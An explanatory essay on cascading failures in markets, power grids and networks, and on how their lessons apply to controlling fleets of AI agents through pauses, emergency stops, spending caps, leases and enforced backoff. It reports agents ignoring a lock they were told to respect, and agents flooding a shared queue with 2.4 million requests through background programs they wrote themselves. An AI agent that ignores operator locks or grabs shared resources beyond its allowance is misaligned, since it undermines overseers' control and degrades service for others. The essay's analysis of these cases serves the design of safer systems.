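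Sarao manipulated prices on the day of the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues, who examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond, judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused it. His orders were far from the current price, and imbalances at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. The study supports the regulators' original account, though it can't rule out that some trading program withdrew in response to those orders. Sarao's admission in a settlement is little evidence that they caused the crash, because he had no special knowledge of how other people's programs had responded.

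Whether a conflict between controllers caused the crash depends on what counts as a conflict. The fund's program had to sell 75,000 contracts, and the fast traders were unwilling to hold more than a few thousand. Those aims were incompatible, like those of a heater set to a higher temperature than the cooler in the same room. But the same incompatibility exists every day, and other buyers normally resolve it by buying and holding the contracts that the fast traders sell. On 6 May those buyers left, and by 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

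When trading resumed, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold before the pause, and it sold them within about six minutes while prices were rising. This is the best evidence that the buyers' absence mattered more than the selling. "Buyers withdrawing together" therefore describes the fall in prices better than "conflict" does, and the volume loop explains why so much selling arrived before the buyers returned.

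### Halts for single shares, and the morning they misfired

In 2010, the futures exchange could pause trading in the E-mini, but no similar rule covered individual shares. Regulators soon introduced one. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes the first version, which halted trading in a share if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. A single mistaken trade at an absurd price was enough to trigger a halt.

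The rule that replaced it, limit up-limit down, sets a band around each share's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies the band is normally 5% either way. Exchanges reject trades outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, they all stop trading the share for five minutes. A separate rule halts the entire market if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. According to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, every American share market adopted both rules.

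On 24 August 2015, after foreign markets fell overnight, American shares opened sharply lower and the bands triggered hundreds of trading halts. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. In Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, an SEC commissioner cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds, about 85% of all halts that day. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts and attributes them all to 327 funds. The two reports agree if 1,278 was the total for all securities, because 85% of that is 1,086. In that case, trading in each of the 327 funds halted more than three times on average, for five minutes each time.

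Some funds traded far below the value of what they owned. Normally that can't last, because traders can buy the cheap fund and sell the shares it contains, bringing the two prices together. But they can only do this while both the fund and its shares are trading. If a fund holds ten shares in equal amounts, and three are halted and might each reopen up to 20% lower, the fund may be worth up to 6% less than the last known share prices suggest, so a careful buyer will offer 6% less. If trading in the fund then stops too, nobody can correct its price. The TRADE reports that an early SEC analysis blamed both the trading rules and the way exchanges opened that morning for making the volatility worse.

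Menkveld blames the 2010 crash on a failure of the links between markets, and the halts damaged those same links. Each halt protected one security from extreme prices, but traders were using that security's price to value other assets.

### Stopping without a diagnosis

Researchers still disagreed about the causes of the flash crash years later, but the exchange's five-second pause started automatically and required no information about who was selling or why. The rule only had to detect that the price was about to jump and then block every step of both loops.

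The five-second pause gave buyers time. While it lasted, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then matched the collected orders in an auction at a single price, as it does every morning. Buyers who had withdrawn for fear of trading a moment too early could return without that risk. The pause would not have slowed the fund's program much, because five seconds is only a twelfth of the minute over which the program measured volume.

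The pause may not have ended the decline by itself. Aldrich and colleagues found that published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to run late at about the time the crash started, so anyone relying on them saw stale prices. Just after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labeled as late. The recovery followed immediately. The team considers its finding preliminary and leaves open whether the pause, the labels or both ended the decline.

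Even if the pause ended the fall in prices, it had two advantages in 2010. Waiting was safe, because a futures contract loses nothing by staying unsold for five seconds. All E-mini trading also took place on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Shares lacked the second advantage. When individual firms stopped their own systems for safety, they removed buyers from markets that stayed open, and Accenture's shares fell to a cent. In 2015 the share markets could stop trading in a security everywhere, but waiting was no longer harmless for the funds.

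### Pausing a fleet of agents

A fleet of agents can contain the same volume loop. Suppose a dispatcher starts one new agent for every ten messages in a project's channel, on the assumption that a busy channel means more work. If each agent posts twelve messages, ten agents post 120, which leads the dispatcher to start twelve more, a loop gain of 1.2. The dispatcher should instead count something that agents can't increase just by posting, such as open tasks, and it needs a maximum number of agents. The fund's program had no price limit that would have stopped it, and neither did the two booksellers' programs on Amazon.

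Many jobs can be paused safely. An agent that writes code in its own copy of a project can stop for an hour and lose only time. Amazon's engineers could switch off their DNS automation worldwide for days because the existing addresses kept working. But an agent that stops after moving half the records from one database to another may leave both unusable, and a paused agent can't renew its leases. A tool should therefore mark the points where an agent may stop, and a pause should let each agent reach the next one. The operator also needs a separate emergency stop for when continuing is worse than leaving a job half done.

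Whether one organization can stop all the agents depends on who runs them. A company whose agents all work through one set of tools can make those tools block every write. This is more dependable than telling the agents to stop, since Cursor's agents ignored a lock they had instructions to respect. The block also has to cover any program that automatically restarts what engineers have shut down, as Puppet did at Reddit. When agents belong to different companies, each company can pause only its own. If five companies' agents share a queue and one company pauses its agents while they hold unfinished items, the others may wait for results that don't come.

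Small pauses can add up to a large one, as they did in August 2015. If an agent's task needs ten services and each is independently paused 5% of the time, all ten are available only about 60% of the time. A pause on one service should therefore also cover the tasks that can't continue without it, and agents should be told which of their readings it affects.

An agent's earlier readings may be stale when a pause ends, so the tools should make it reread what its next step depends on before it continues. The auction at the end of a trading halt serves a similar purpose, since traders can revise their orders before any of them is executed.

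There is little evidence from real fleets. Cursor's ban on changes with errors amounted to an unplanned halt, and it failed because the agents stayed active. Cursor's later block on overgrown files is closer to a proper trading halt, because it applies to one file, stops every agent except the one making the repair, and ends when the repair is finished. However, Cursor reports no separate test of the block.

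A spending cap is the simplest pause to automate, but it has to apply to the whole fleet. Forty agents with a limit of $50 each can spend $2,000 without any of them breaking its limit. The cap also needs an up-to-date count of spending. If bills arrive ten minutes late and the fleet spends $8 a minute, it will exceed the cap by $80 before it stops. A tool can avoid this by reserving each call's maximum cost before the call starts and releasing the unused part afterwards.

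Spending is a poor measure of harm, however, because an agent can delete a database for less than a cent. A spending cap therefore has to be combined with a limit on destructive actions, such as how many servers or records the fleet may remove in an hour without a person's approval.

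## Protection relays and cascading blackouts

Trading firms that switched off their own systems in May 2010 protected themselves but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Equipment on a power grid also disconnects to protect itself, and the equipment around it then has to carry its load.

### How relays take turns

A protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault such as a short circuit. Engineers then say that the line or generator has tripped. A fast trip saves the equipment and stops the fault from disturbing the rest of the grid.

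Ideally, only the breakers closest to the fault open. But breakers and relays sometimes fail, so relays further away have to act as backups without acting first. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003, explains how the most common line relay does this. It divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance:

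Z = V / I

A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so Z falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. The relay compares Z with limits for three overlapping zones:

| Zone | What it covers | Delay before tripping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest 80% of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Short |
| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | 1 to 2 seconds |

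If a short circuit happens on the next line, that line's own relays should disconnect it almost immediately, and readings then return to normal before the zone 3 delay runs out. If the nearer relays fail, the zone 3 relay trips its own line, which cuts off more of the grid than necessary but stops the fault. The delays alone determine which relay acts first, so the relays don't need to exchange messages.

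The weakness is in zone 3, where a relay has to respond to a fairly small drop in impedance (Z) to detect distant faults. A heavy load and low voltage can produce the same drop on a line that has no fault.

### Ohio, August 2003

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. on 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio touched trees. These were real faults, and the relays correctly disconnected the lines. The power shifted to other lines, including the Sammis-Star line. By 4:05 p.m. that line was carrying 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at its Star end was 90.8% of normal. Its apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current, was therefore about 76% of its value at rated current and normal voltage. That was low enough for a zone 3 relay to register a distant fault and disconnect the line.

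| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips with no fault on it |
| 4:08:59 to 4:09:06 | Two more lines trip, which cuts northern Ohio's main paths from the south and west |
| 4:10:38.6 | The last high-voltage line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania trips |
| 4:10:39 | Power surges around Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 megawatts, up from about 300 |
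| 4:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have stopped |

The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

Such a cascade speeds up because each failure leaves fewer lines to carry the same load. Suppose five identical lines share 350 megawatts, so each carries 70, and each relay trips at 90. If one line fails, the other four carry 87.5 each and stay in service. If a second fails, the remaining three would have to carry about 117 each, so all three trip.

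After the Sammis-Star line tripped, another thirteen important lines tripped in less than five minutes, either on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays whose settings made them behave like zone 3 relays. The task force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Without the quick trips, each overloaded line might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before it heated up, sagged and touched something. One smaller line did last about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating.

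Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy, the local utility, had no automatic system for this, and its operators didn't try to do it manually. Their control room alarms had also failed, so they knew little about the state of their grid.

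Disconnection also helped to contain the blackout. Most of New England separated from the failing area with roughly enough generation for its own customers, and kept its power. If relays never tripped under stress, such areas could have stayed connected to the failing area.

### A minimum tolerance for load

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, responded with the standard PRC-023. US regulators approved it in March 2010 (FERC, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, 2010). The standard gives owners thirteen criteria to choose from for each line. Under the first, the relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a load lasting about four hours. Owners must check this at 85% of normal voltage. NERC's sixth version of the standard keeps the same figures.

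At 150% of rated current and 85% of normal voltage, the apparent impedance is 57% of its value at full load. On the Sammis-Star line it was 76%, so a relay that met this criterion would probably have left the line in service. The comparison is rough because a relay's limit also depends on how much of the flow is reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing work. Sammis-Star was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day, which made the reading look more like a fault.

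A relay that meets the standard tolerates more load, but it may miss some distant faults that it would otherwise have backed up. Owners then need another form of backup for those faults.

### Nine gigawatts with one threshold

In Germany, the danger was that many devices would respond at the same moment. From 2005 and 2006, connection rules required solar panels and other small generators to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys. A high frequency means generation exceeds demand, so switching off some generation is the right response. Solar power was negligible at the time, so it hardly mattered that every installation had the same threshold.

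By 2011 this had become a serious risk. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites a study that found about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could shut down abruptly at 50.2 Hz on a sunny day. Continental Europe's fast reserves can cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If a surplus of 1 gigawatt had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the shutdown would have turned it into a shortage of 8 gigawatts.

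The replacement rule for new installations dates from April 2011, according to the *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, a German forum on grid technology. Solar systems now switch off in stages at different frequencies, as Clean Energy Wire explains, and inverters, which connect panels to the grid, lower their output further as the frequency rises. Europe has required this behaviour since 2018.

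Suppose the 9 gigawatts were split equally among thirteen thresholds, evenly spaced from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz. Each step would remove about 0.7 gigawatts. With a surplus of 1 gigawatt, the first step would leave a surplus of 0.3. If the frequency still rose to the next threshold, the second step would leave a shortage of 0.4, which the reserves could easily cover. Inverters can avoid even these small jumps by reducing their output gradually, much as large generators do under droop control. If every inverter cut its output by 4% for each 0.1 Hz above 50.2, the 9 gigawatts would fall by 0.36 at 50.3 Hz.

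Retrofitting existing rooftop installations took years, though different thresholds would have cost almost nothing if the original rule had included them. A July 2012 ordinance gave Germany three years to do the work. pv magazine (2014) reported that systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, and that the retrofit was delayed because grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. In *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, expected the German and Italian programmes to finish at the end of 2015 or possibly a year later.

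### Data centres that count to three

Customers' equipment can also disconnect all at once. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, an area with many data centres. About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disconnected from the grid without warning, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

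Most faults on power lines are temporary, so when a line trips, its controls automatically reconnect it to see whether the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, and the controls tried to reconnect the line three times at each end. The initial fault and these attempts produced six voltage dips, at about 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's relays cleared the fault correctly each time.

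Data centres have batteries that cover such short dips. But many also have a control that counts the dips. It typically moves the site to backup power after three within a minute and keeps it there until a person switches it back. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, data centres drawing about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

The grid coped, with the frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz against a normal 60. Operators had to lower the voltage, which had risen to 7% above normal. Both controls had sensible purposes, but together they made one broken part look like a failing grid. Route flap damping similarly counted one failed link as four flaps. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they set the timing of reconnection attempts. If the third dip had come more than a minute after the first, and later dips had been equally spread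 out, a typical counter would not have reached three. However, spacing out the attempts would sometimes make customers on a line with a temporary fault wait longer for power.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 did start to spread. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. With less load on the grid, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two amounts combined. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

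PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for such customers by the end of 2026. Rules on how large a disturbance these customers must tolerate without disconnecting will come later, probably in 2027.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The same loop between disconnection and rising voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

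Voltage rises when the grid produces more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded lines produce it, and many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that day. Renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so a plant that generated less also absorbed less, and one that tripped absorbed nothing.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32 p.m.

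| Time (p.m., local) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
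| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Albustami and Taha estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) that the first reduction left about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) unabsorbed. The Granada trip removed another 165 megavars of absorption. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants and brought their relays closer to tripping. At Granada, the voltage on the main network was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, below the usual European limit of 420. But relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or behind its transformer, where the voltage can be too high while the control room's readings look normal.

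Plants also had very little voltage margin. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

The emergency plans worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which helps if generation is short. But this also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade.

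T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections in Spain broke the applicable requirements, and that the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the early trips. Some plants had relay thresholds below the permitted level, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The panel recommends that grid operators check these settings, that generators respond to voltage directly, and that equipment for absorbing reactive power switch on automatically.

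### No setting in dispute

In Ohio, by contrast, every zone 3 relay followed its settings. Each relay operated its own breaker, so there was no conflict over control like the one between Puppet and Reddit's engineers over the autoscaler. The cascade spread because each trip shifted load onto other lines.

Most of the methods for resolving conflicts over shared settings would therefore have done little. Field ownership would have changed nothing, because each breaker already had an owner. A version check would not have stopped the trips, because the relays' readings were current. A lock that allowed only one relay to trip at a time would have been dangerous, because a line with a real fault might have had to wait to be disconnected. It helped to change how long a relay waits, how much load it tolerates and how much equipment disconnects at the same threshold.

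### Agents that respond to incidents

Security teams now expect a related problem with AI agents. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), James Robinson, head of information security at Netskope, imagines six agents contacting one analyst about the same suspicious email. The article describes no actual case. Robinson suggests that an agent should be able to recognise when another has already claimed an incident. Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture would use the systems that already assign cases to human analysts, and Khiro Mishra of Shieldient would give each agent a narrower job.

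Fleets of agents could borrow from relay coordination by naming one agent as the first responder for each type of incident and giving its backups a delay. The delay has to exceed the time the first responder normally needs, which is harder to predict for an agent than for a breaker. If the first responder finishes 95% of incidents within ten minutes, a backup that waits ten minutes will still duplicate its work in one incident out of twenty. And whenever the first responder has crashed, an attacker gets ten minutes undisturbed. Requiring the first responder to claim the incident within 30 seconds would let the backup wait only slightly longer than that. The claim should be a lease that expires unless renewed, so that a backup can take over if the agent crashes after making it.

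A backup usually has less information about the affected system than the first responder, and its actions may be broader. It is therefore likely to mistake an overload for a fault, as the Sammis-Star relay did. An agent may notice that a server is responding slowly, conclude that it is broken or under attack, and take it out of service. If ten servers are each 85% busy, removing one raises the others to 94%, and removing a second pushes the remaining eight past 100%. More servers then respond slowly, which gives the agent more reason to remove them. Amazon's load balancers took healthy capacity out of service in much the same way in October 2025.

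A tolerance like the one in PRC-023 would require a server to stay in service at any load it can safely carry for a while, even if it responds slowly. An agent can also look for evidence that a line relay lacks. Before isolating a server, it could check whether traffic has increased everywhere or only that server is affected. This check may take a minute, so a confirmed break-in still needs a faster rule, just as a relay trips a line without delay for a fault in zone 1.

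Agents also need to tolerate brief disturbances, so they should count faults, not the errors each one produces. If a program retries a failed request six times, an agent that moves a service to its backup site after three errors will move it because of a single fault. The agent should count those retries as one failed request. The Virginia data centres stayed on backup power long after the grid had recovered, so an agent also needs a rule for moving the service back. NERC warns that large loads should return to the grid gradually, and agents should return traffic gradually too.

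Fleets of agents could apply the German remedy by replacing an all-or-nothing response with a graded one. Suppose forty agents each manage one service in a cloud region, and all have instructions to leave when the region's error rate passes 5%. Other regions would then receive forty services at once. If each agent instead moved 10% of its traffic for every percentage point above 5%, the agents would move only a tenth of the load at an error rate of 6%, and could see whether the region recovered before moving more.

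Even a graded response can overload whatever receives the load, so an agent should check the spare capacity there before moving anything. Power engineers have started to automate such checks. Albustami and Taha's program uses a grid's current state to calculate whether the voltage after each possible trip or switching action would trip other relays before the available controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' response time. The results depend on knowing the relays' settings, and where data were missing the program reported that it couldn't confirm a plant was safe. An operator of AI agents could similarly list the thresholds at which each agent withdraws a service, then test how losing each service would affect the rest.

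## Congestion, backing off and agents that all act alike

In October 1986, data speeds between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. More of these "congestion collapses" followed on the internet. The computers' targets were compatible, but they ran similar software that responded to delay by sending more data, which lengthened the delay. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes a fix that changed only the computers at the two ends of each connection and needed no messages between competing senders.

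### Slowing down on loss

Computers send data in small units called packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. If no acknowledgement comes back in time, the sender sends the packet again. The standard at the time suggested waiting for twice the average round-trip time. That was long enough on a quiet network, but round-trip times vary more as queues fill. At 75% of capacity, Jacobson expected them to vary by a factor of sixteen. Senders therefore sent second copies of packets that were still waiting in a queue, which made the queue longer. Buildkite's autoscaler later worsened its own overload in much the same way.

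The first part of the fix was a better timer, based on both the average round-trip time and how much it varies. If a resent packet also goes unacknowledged, the sender waits exponentially longer before each further attempt, a method called exponential backoff. With a reliable timer, a missing acknowledgement nearly always means a lost packet. The cause is nearly always an overflowing queue, because on most routes damage destroys fewer than 1% of packets. Senders could therefore treat loss as a sign of congestion.

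The second part limits the number of packets a sender may have in transit, called its window. Suppose a sender loses a packet when its window is 16. It records half of that, 8, as a threshold and starts again with a window of 1. The window doubles each round trip until it reaches the threshold, then grows by one packet per round trip until the next loss, so its size goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 10 and so on.

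Senders cut their rate sharply because queues in an overloaded network grow exponentially, and senders have to cut back at least as fast. They raise it slowly because exponential growth all the way up would overshoot, and a network is much easier to fill than to drain.

Jacobson tested the window rules with four simultaneous transfers over one slow link, using settings chosen to cause congestion.

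| | Without the window rules | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Packets that were repeats | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speeds of the four transfers (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Capacity wasted (of 25 kilobytes per second) | about 6 | almost none |

### How two senders reach equal shares

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explain why senders that raise their rates by a constant amount and cut them by a fraction also divide capacity fairly. In their model, all senders receive the same signal, which shows only whether the network is overloaded. No sender knows the network's capacity, how many other senders there are or how much they send.

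Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round. Sender A starts at 70 and sender B at 10. Each adds 5 per round, and both halve their rate when the total exceeds 100.

| Overload | A before the cut | B before the cut | A after | B after | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85 | 25 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Second | 67.5 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 18.8 | 15 |
| Third | 58.8 | 43.8 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 7.5 |
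| Fourth | 54.4 | 46.9 | 27.2 | 23.4 | 3.8 |

Adding 5 to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. The senders therefore approach equal shares from any starting point. If they cut their rates by subtracting a constant instead, A would always send 60 more packets than B. If their rates rose and fell by percentages, A would always send seven times as much as B.

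The total never settles, because the senders have to keep probing for unused capacity. Larger steps bring it to the goal sooner but cause larger swings. Chiu and Jain also assume that every sender gets the same signal at the same time. *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) calls this assumption unrealistic. In Jacobson's test, for example, the two slower transfers went to computers with older software that acknowledged packets in batches, so their senders transmitted in bursts. These transfers lost packets about three times as often as the other two, and so slowed down more often.

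The scheme also depends on senders complying. If A ignored the signal and stayed at 85, B would swing between about 10 and 20. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that congestion control fell to the end computers because the internet's designers couldn't assume that every network could refuse traffic at its entrance. Jacobson recognised this weakness and noted that only the gateways where different senders' traffic meets have enough information to enforce fair shares, which they can do by dropping most packets from a sender that takes too much.

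### Random delay

Backing off fails if all the programs retry at the same moment. Suppose 100 programs contact a server that accepts ten requests a second and rejects the rest. Ten succeed, and the other 90 wait one second and try again together. If they double their wait after each failure, they still retry together, so only ten succeed each time and the last ten get through after 511 seconds. If each of the 90 instead retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, the server receives fewer than five requests a second on average and accepts nearly all of them.

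Engineers call this random delay jitter. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes randomness more generally as a way to avoid systematically making the same mistake when a machine lacks the information to choose well.

Machines can become synchronised even if they start at different times. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied routers that each sent an update every two minutes. A router restarted its timer only after processing any updates that had arrived while it prepared its own. Routers whose updates overlapped therefore restarted their timers together, and others gradually joined the group. On one network, all the routers were synchronised within hours of a restart. In the paper's model, adding a single router can take a network from no synchronisation to almost complete synchronisation. Preventing this takes a surprising amount of randomness,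 since routers that need 0.3 seconds to process an update would have to vary their timers by at least a second.

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because a program that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retries at several layers of software also multiply. If a request passes through five layers and each makes three attempts, the database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 requests instead of one. Amazon therefore prefers to retry in only one layer. Since 2016, its standard client software has also automatically given each program an allowance of retries and limited further retries to a fixed rate once the allowance runs out.

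Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backing off helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total amount of work. It does so when a fixed number of workers each finish or abandon one request before starting the next. It doesn't help when new requests keep coming from visitors or processes that get no signal that others have backed off.

### Copies of one model

Random delay matters more for agents if copies of a model make the same choices. Anthropic found several signs of this in the same 2026 research that included the fight over the three rewrites. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents was asked to build something impressive, over half chose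 either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could message each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic reports no comparison with people, who might also pick obvious names for the same project. The more worrying result came from a shared job queue with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second to get their jobs in. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

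Asking more often makes sense for a single agent, because it is more likely to ask just as a place in the queue opens. When all the agents do it, they lose that advantage and the queue receives more requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the queue could have accepted, so the extra requests may have been wasted without reducing the number of finished jobs.

Similarity isn't always harmful. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of one model did well in games that reward both players for making the same choice, because they tended to settle on the same obvious option. In games that reward different choices, they were more likely to choose the same option than different ones. Knowing that the other player was a copy gave them no way to decide who should take which option.

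A shared queue is closer to the second kind of game. Theorists study such games with the El Farol Bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it won't be crowded. If everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is crowded. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), earlier work showed that simple players can keep attendance near the bar's capacity if their strategies are varied and uncorrelated, and that this variety matters more than how clever each player is. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) notes that a group with identical strategies either repeats a cycle or leaves capacity unused.

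Agents don't always compete for shared capacity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents in a game about dividing network resources tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and the setting allowed everyone to gain. This suggests that whether agents flood a queue depends on the setting as well as the model.

### Five agents and five forks

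*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to test how agents share resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork at once, they deadlock, each waiting for a fork that a neighbour holds.

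Copies of one model played all five philosophers for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held or wait. In one version all five chose at the same time, and in the other they took turns and saw the results of earlier moves. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran each model 20 or 30 times per version and compared the model with players that chose moves at random.

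| Player | Deadlocks, all choosing at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

With so few runs, GPT-5.2 can't be distinguished from random play, and most of the differences between the other models are uncertain. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates. Random players rarely deadlocked, but they ate fewer meals than GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok when all players chose at once.

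Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns has a different cause. Its agents spent 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted the resulting standoffs as deadlocks when time ran out. The Claude groups still ate at least as much on average as the Gemini groups, which recorded no deadlocks, so the turn-taking column is a poor guide to how much the groups got done.

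The team then tried different arrangements with Gemini, the model that deadlocked most often, with all agents choosing at once.

| Arrangement | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
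| Instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

A single round of messages didn't help, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and had no chance to revise them. Three rounds worked, although agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Using three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model.

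The fixed order worked best. Even-numbered philosophers took their right fork first, and odd-numbered ones their left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one that misses it holds nothing, so its other fork stays free. All 20 runs produced the same number of meals, so the agents evidently followed the rule closely. But some philosophers ate much more often than others. Occasional waiting also prevented deadlocks, but the group ate less than half as much.

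Ten Gemini philosophers deadlocked in only 10% of runs, but this is weak support for using larger fleets. If philosophers deadlocked unless at least one acted differently, and each did so independently, a 90% deadlock rate with five would imply about 81% with ten. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a larger table has many more arrangements in which somebody can eat, but they don't test this.

DPBench is also a game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that it measures a score in that game, not a result that a user would care about. But DPBench does show that one paragraph of instructions can matter more than the choice of model.

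### Limits the model can't ignore

Software makes internet senders back off automatically, and an operator can arrange the same for agents. The tool that submits jobs could enforce a minimum wait after each rejection, lengthen it after repeated failures and add a random delay. No agent would have to understand congestion or agree to cooperate. If 40 agents each contacted a queue 30 times a second, the queue would receive 72,000 requests a minute. A limit of one request per agent per minute would reduce that to 40.

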